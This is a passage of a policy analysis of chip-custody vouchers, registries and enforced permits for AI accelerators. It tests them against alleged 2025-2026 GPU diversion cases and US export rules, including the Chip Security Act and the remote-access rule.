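Vouchers for dies would add a lot of work for little benefit, because nobody can easily pull a die out of a finished module and sell it. Dies could go missing before packaging, but a factory can check for that by comparing its counts of good dies and finished modules.

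A voucher for the whole server, by contrast, can stay valid after a module is removed. Suppose O removes one module, sells it to P and puts a broken one in its place. The server can still answer every challenge using its device key, which is perhaps in a TPM on the main board. The voucher still passes every check, and a visitor who counts the modules will find eight. AMD puts 72 GPUs into a single Helios rack, so an owner could remove dozens of modules without changing the rack's voucher.

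With one voucher per module, O could still sell the module without adding an entry. But a registry that challenged all eight modules would receive only seven answers and know which module was missing, unless P helped O by relaying the challenge.

One compromise would be to issue a single voucher per server, with hashes of the eight modules' certificates in the extra-data field. The hashes would add 384 bytes, and each seller would sign once instead of eight times. The modules could prove their identities through attestation, and Intel already offers a service that handles up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request and returns a separate result for each. However, O would have to file a new list after every repair, and P would receive no voucher for the module it bought.

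The module is therefore probably the best unit, because it is the smallest part that someone can easily remove and resell. Software can handle the extra signatures.

### Should a module run without a registration?

FDO helps O take control of a module, but it does not stop the module from computing without a voucher. The designers of a custody scheme have to decide what an unregistered holder should lose.

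| Approach | What an unregistered holder loses | If the registry breaks down | How a smuggler could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive record | Nothing | Records go out of date | Ignore it |
| Condition for warranty and updates | Repairs and firmware fixes | Honest holders wait for service | Do without, or copy updates from another customer |
| Enforced registration | Use of the module | Modules stop when their permits expire | Have a registered company request permits, or break the chip's security |

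A passive record is the easiest to introduce because a mistake in it can't shut down a data centre, but it gives smugglers no reason to take part.

Maker M could put some pressure on holders by offering repairs and updates only for registered modules. Before sending an update, M would look up the module in the registry and have the module sign a fresh random number. To stop customers from passing the update on, M would also have to issue a separate approval for each module, which the firmware would check before installing anything. This would put little pressure on a buyer who never expected a warranty. Unregistered modules would also keep any security flaws that the updates fix, including modules held by honest buyers who made a paperwork mistake.

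Enforced registration would need a mechanism outside FDO. One possible design works like this:

1. The module generates a random number, and O sends it to the registry.
2. The registry checks O's registration and signs a permit that contains the number and a limit on running time.
3. The module's firmware verifies the permit and counts down the remaining time in protected storage.
4. When the time runs out, the firmware refuses to start new work until it receives another permit.

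The module needs neither a trustworthy clock nor an internet connection, so staff at a closed data centre could carry permits in on a drive. Some of the parts already exist. If a chip's fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra won't start firmware that the owner hasn't signed. Unlike a permit, though, that feature enforces the owner's wishes rather than someone else's.

In 2024, James Petrie proposed a related scheme called offline licensing, in which a chip would stop working unless it had an unused licence from a regulator. He argued that a firmware update could add this to existing chips that verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and have secure storage. He acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat it, but thought they might be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The CHIPS Alliance does not require Caliptra to resist attacks that open the chip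 package, and a smuggler has the chips in hand and plenty of time to try them.

Even if the chip's security held, O could sell a module to P and keep requesting permits for it. But enforcement would at least force O to continue helping P, which would give investigators more chances to notice than a single sale would.

Buyers have a strong objection to permits, which is that losing one by mistake could interrupt a training run. Suppose a run uses 10,000 modules, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing its permit by mistake in a given month. There is then about a 10 per cent chance each month that at least one module drops out and interrupts the run. Longer permits would help with registry outages. If each permit lasted 90 days and O renewed it every 30, the registry could be down for almost 60 days before any module stopped. But a module sold just after a renewal could run for another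 90 days without O's help.

Hillier and Zhang's design shows how a lock can go wrong even when it serves the owner. An attacker who intercepts a device in transit can lock it with their own key so that it won't start. Mistakes by staff can also leave the rightful owner unable to unlock it. Hillier and Zhang therefore let the maker override the lock during repairs. An enforced registry would need a similar override, and thieves and governments would want access to it.

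Governments could misuse the registry. Whoever signs the permits could shut down data centres in another country during a trade dispute, without sending an inspector or going to court there. The registry could reduce this risk by requiring signatures from bodies in several countries, but each body might then be able to block renewals for honest operators. Long-lasting permits would give operators time to react, but the operators would still depend on a foreign decision.

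Chip makers worry that customers will avoid hardware that someone else can switch off. In August 2025, NVIDIA publicly rejected kill switches, arguing that they would help hackers and hostile actors and damage trust in American technology. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Petrie argued that licensing could increase sales by letting makers supply customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. For that to happen, governments would have to relax their rules in exchange, and those customers would have to accept the chips.

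It seems better to start with a passive record and conditions on service. This would show how often honest operators miss renewals before a missed renewal could disable a module. But it wouldn't stop a buyer who can manage without the maker's service, and only enforced registration would put much pressure on that buyer.

### Chips already sold

M could add FDO to some modules already in use, since the FIDO Alliance allows companies to install credentials after manufacture if the site is physically secure. O would install new firmware, and the module would create its HMAC secret. M would check O's purchase records and the module's attestation report, then sign the voucher's first entry to O's key. The voucher would look like a direct sale from M to O, so M should use the extra-data field to state that the module was enrolled after manufacture and give the enrolment date. Sales before that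 date would appear only in the companies' own records.

For many modules, it would be simpler to skip FDO and enrol the identity the module already has. The operator would submit the module's certificate and a fresh signature, and the registry would list the operator as the holder. If an attestation service handled eight modules per request, an operator with 100,000 modules would need 12,500 requests, which software could send automatically. Older chips without individual keys would have to be identified by serial numbers and physical inspections, which are easier to fake than a signature.

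Companies with diverted modules would have little reason to enrol them, but the search would narrow if everyone else enrolled theirs. If M had made a million modules and holders enrolled 900,000, investigators would have 100,000 left to explain. Many of those would be broken, scrapped or in storage, so M could encourage honest holders to report them by extending the warranty on the modules they still use.

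Enforced registration would be much harder to add after the sale. O could refuse the firmware update and keep running the old version, perhaps for years. M could make its newer software require the update, but O would lose features unless it accepted a restriction that wasn't part of the original purchase. Smugglers' customers would be the least likely to install the update, so the restriction would fall mainly on operators who were already willing to cooperate.

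## Would vouchers have exposed known chip diversion?

US court papers and official statements from 2025 and 2026 describe several schemes for getting AI chips past export controls, in enough detail to work out what vouchers would have shown. Suppose a fairly strict custody system had been in force. Each accelerator module has its own voucher, every seller must add an entry, and a registry receives each entry with the buyer's verified name and a declared site. The registry only keeps records, so modules run even if they aren't registered.

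### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The largest case is an indictment that federal prosecutors in New York unsealed in March 2026. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and broker. The charges are unproven. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in a statement printed by Fortune (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its compliance rules.

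Prosecutors say the scheme involved about $2.5 billion of server purchases in 2024 and 2025. The buyer was a front company. The servers allegedly went through Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China, with repackaging and false papers on the way. Converge Digest puts the value diverted in a few weeks of spring 2025 at about $510 million. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the servers contained about 80,000 Nvidia chips.

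The conspirators allegedly showed the manufacturer's visiting compliance staff thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters. Surveillance video shows Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between genuine boxes and dummies, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

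| Step | Who would have signed an entry | What would still have been false |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker sells modules to the server maker | The chip maker | Nothing |
| The server maker sells servers to the front company | The server maker | The declared end user and site |
| Brokers repackage the servers and ship them to China | Nobody | The shipping papers |
| Compliance staff visit the warehouse | Nobody | The serial numbers on the dummies |

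The front company really did buy the servers, so every signature would have been genuine and the files would have passed every check.

The device keys would have been much more useful. A dummy has no working module inside, so it can't sign a random number. If half the servers in the warehouse were dummies, an inspector who picked five at random and switched them on would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. Nvidia's newer GPUs have built-in keys and could answer such a challenge without FDO. The vouchers would have added a list of the keys this buyer was supposed to have, so the conspirators couldn't have passed the inspection with someone else's servers.

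A registry might also have helped detect the diversion earlier. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the front company lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, 80,000 chips would draw 80 megawatts before cooling, and the registry's operator could have compared that figure with the declared site's power capacity. Supermicro already had its own sales totals, but one of the accused was among its most senior executives, so the totals would have been safer with someone outside the company.

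### A shell buyer in Texas

In the second case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling, according to the Justice Department. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. Click2Houston (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company in Sugar Land, Texas, and mentions falsified shipping documents. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China.

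Vouchers would have recorded ownership passing from Nvidia, perhaps through a distributor or server builder, to Hao Global. Hao Global and its owner were real, so they would probably have passed the vetting. Only the declared use and site would have been false. The exports would have added no entries, so the registry would still have listed the chips as the property of a business in Texas.

If the registry had required every module to answer a challenge within 30 days of sale, the first warning would have come in November 2024, when modules sold in October became overdue. That was about six months before the scheme ended. Hsu might have explained the first batch by claiming that the modules were in storage, but that claim would have become harder to believe with each new batch, and a visit to the declared site could have shown whether it was true.

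The voucher would have been most useful after the chips had been diverted. If a single chip had turned up in Shenzhen, the last entry in its voucher would have led investigators to Hao Global, and the registry could have listed everything else the company had bought. Epoch AI notes that, in smuggling generally, catching a repeat offender once can reveal the earlier shipments too.

Hsu's case was part of Operation Gatekeeper, a larger investigation in which the authorities seized more than $50 million in GPUs, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. They also arrested Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors accuse both of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company, according to Arnold & Porter's (2025) summary of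 the charging documents. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* reports that smugglers relabelled chips with the name "SANDKYAN".

New labels can fool a customs officer who checks only the labels on boxes. No smuggler would hand over a voucher that contradicted the label, but the officer could challenge the module's device key and look up its certificate in the registry, which would show the true maker and the last registered holder. The officer would still need a reason to open that box and a test server on site.

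### A shortfall of 50,000 GPUs

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a weaker case legally. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* found no public charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026, and notes that most of the account comes from unnamed officials. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs after its founding in 2023, but that Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

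The other 50,000 might have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Vouchers for all 136,000 chips would have ended at Megaspeed's key unless Megaspeed reported a resale. If Nvidia had challenged every module it found, it would have had the certificates of the 50,000 that didn't respond. Megaspeed would then have had to account for specific chips, and a repair shop or customs service could have recognised one found elsewhere. This is probably the clearest gain in any of these cases, because the two totals were already available but didn't show which chips were missing.

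### How many chips are there to find?

The alleged cases that Epoch AI collected add up to about 157,000 chips. Epoch AI puts their combined computing capacity at about 282,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of that capacity, and both were unproven when Epoch AI published its count in April 2026.

Epoch AI estimated the true total in two ways. It first took the alleged diversion, discounted it for error, and scaled it up to account for undiscovered schemes. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but treated anything from 10 to 80 per cent as plausible. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. It then made a separate estimate from resales, multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles and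 adding an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers. This gave 700,000.

The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's. In numbers of chips, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
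| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated its figure from known cases. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for the resale side of its estimate, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

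A registry would struggle to follow up diversion on this scale. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 280,000 diverted chips. At that rate, a registry that ran monthly checks would have about 23,000 newly missing modules to investigate each month, as well as false alarms from honest operators.

### What US law requires in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no general US statute requires companies to track AI chips after sale. The Chip Security Act would require this, but Congress has not passed it.

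The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Its main provisions, as quoted by Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would work like this:

- Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable.
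- The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count.
- Within the same year, Commerce must issue a rule that requires companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is free of diversion, including when there are signs of tampering.
- Commerce may keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip.

A voucher alone would probably not qualify as a mechanism, because valid signatures don't show whether a chip has reached a forbidden country. But it could identify the end user for Commerce's record.

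The Hao Global case also shows a gap in the bill. The duty applies to exports and foreign transfers, but a smuggler who buys from a seller inside the US doesn't declare an export. To close the gap, makers would have to fit the mechanism to chips for domestic customers as well.

Lawmakers are trying to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with two other export-control measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act covers chip-making equipment. When lawmakers moved in July to include the three measures, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval the package needed (Faisal,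 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so the Act's tracking provisions may differ from the March version.

Nvidia has acted ahead of the law. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, but it gave no start date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

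### Remote use leaves no entry

A Chinese company that can rent a chip in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle one. Epoch AI left such arrangements out of its estimate and noted in April that US rules generally permitted them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed that. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

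Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains when a licence is required. A company needs one to export, re-export or transfer covered chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, at one data centre or several linked ones. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

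Suppose an operator in Malaysia onboards 5,000 modules for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. The rule covers this change of use even after a lawful export. But the modules stay in their racks and the owner key stays the same, so every voucher entry remains correct. The modules would also pass a location check, and an inspector would find all 5,000. Investigators would have to look at contracts, payments and network logs instead.

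The rule could still give companies a reason to keep their vouchers up to date. It adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers with US headquarters. BIS could make an up-to-date voucher a condition of each licence.

### What does each check prove?

Vouchers, location checks and inspections establish different facts about different moments.

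| Check | What a successful result proves | About which moment |
|---|---|---|
| Voucher entry | The seller's key passed the module to the buyer's key | An unknown time before someone first recorded the entry |
| Challenge to the device key | Something with that key could answer | The time of the reply |
| Location check by signal delay | Something with that key was within a certain distance of a known server | The time of the reply |
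| Inspection by eye | Objects with the right labels were at the site | The day of the visit |
| Inspection with a challenge | The registered modules were at the site | The day of the visit |

The challenges and location checks assume that nobody has extracted the device key from the module.

Nvidia's tool uses data from the servers and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signal delay limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a chip's signed reply within 4 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a cheat can't shorten that time. The time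 the chip spends signing also matters, since every unexplained millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in China, but not from one in a data centre just across the strait in Malaysia.

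Timing the responses to challenges would close one of the largest gaps in a voucher scheme, because an operator could relay challenges to a secretly sold module only over short distances. Vouchers would also make location checks more useful, because a chip's position means little unless the registry records who should have it and where. Neither method can determine why a chip doesn't respond. It may be in storage or may have been diverted to Shenzhen, so someone has to check in person.

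Inspectors could therefore concentrate on operators with many silent modules, but they would need to arrive with little warning. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which would let a company move things around before the auditors come. The staged warehouse supports this objection. Epoch AI also describes a $120 million order whose size triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, and still counts the 2,400 chips in that case as smuggled.

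Supporters of tracking want something like a tag on every chip. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Faisal, said any chip that leaves the US "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

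Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, so tracking is evidently feasible for customers who cooperate. The objection that tracking is untested is stronger, because the tool relies partly on data from servers that the operator controls, and a dishonest operator could tamper with that data or leave the chips offline. The Commerce Department could test this by hiring a team to move a few dozen enrolled chips to another country and seeing whether anyone noticed.
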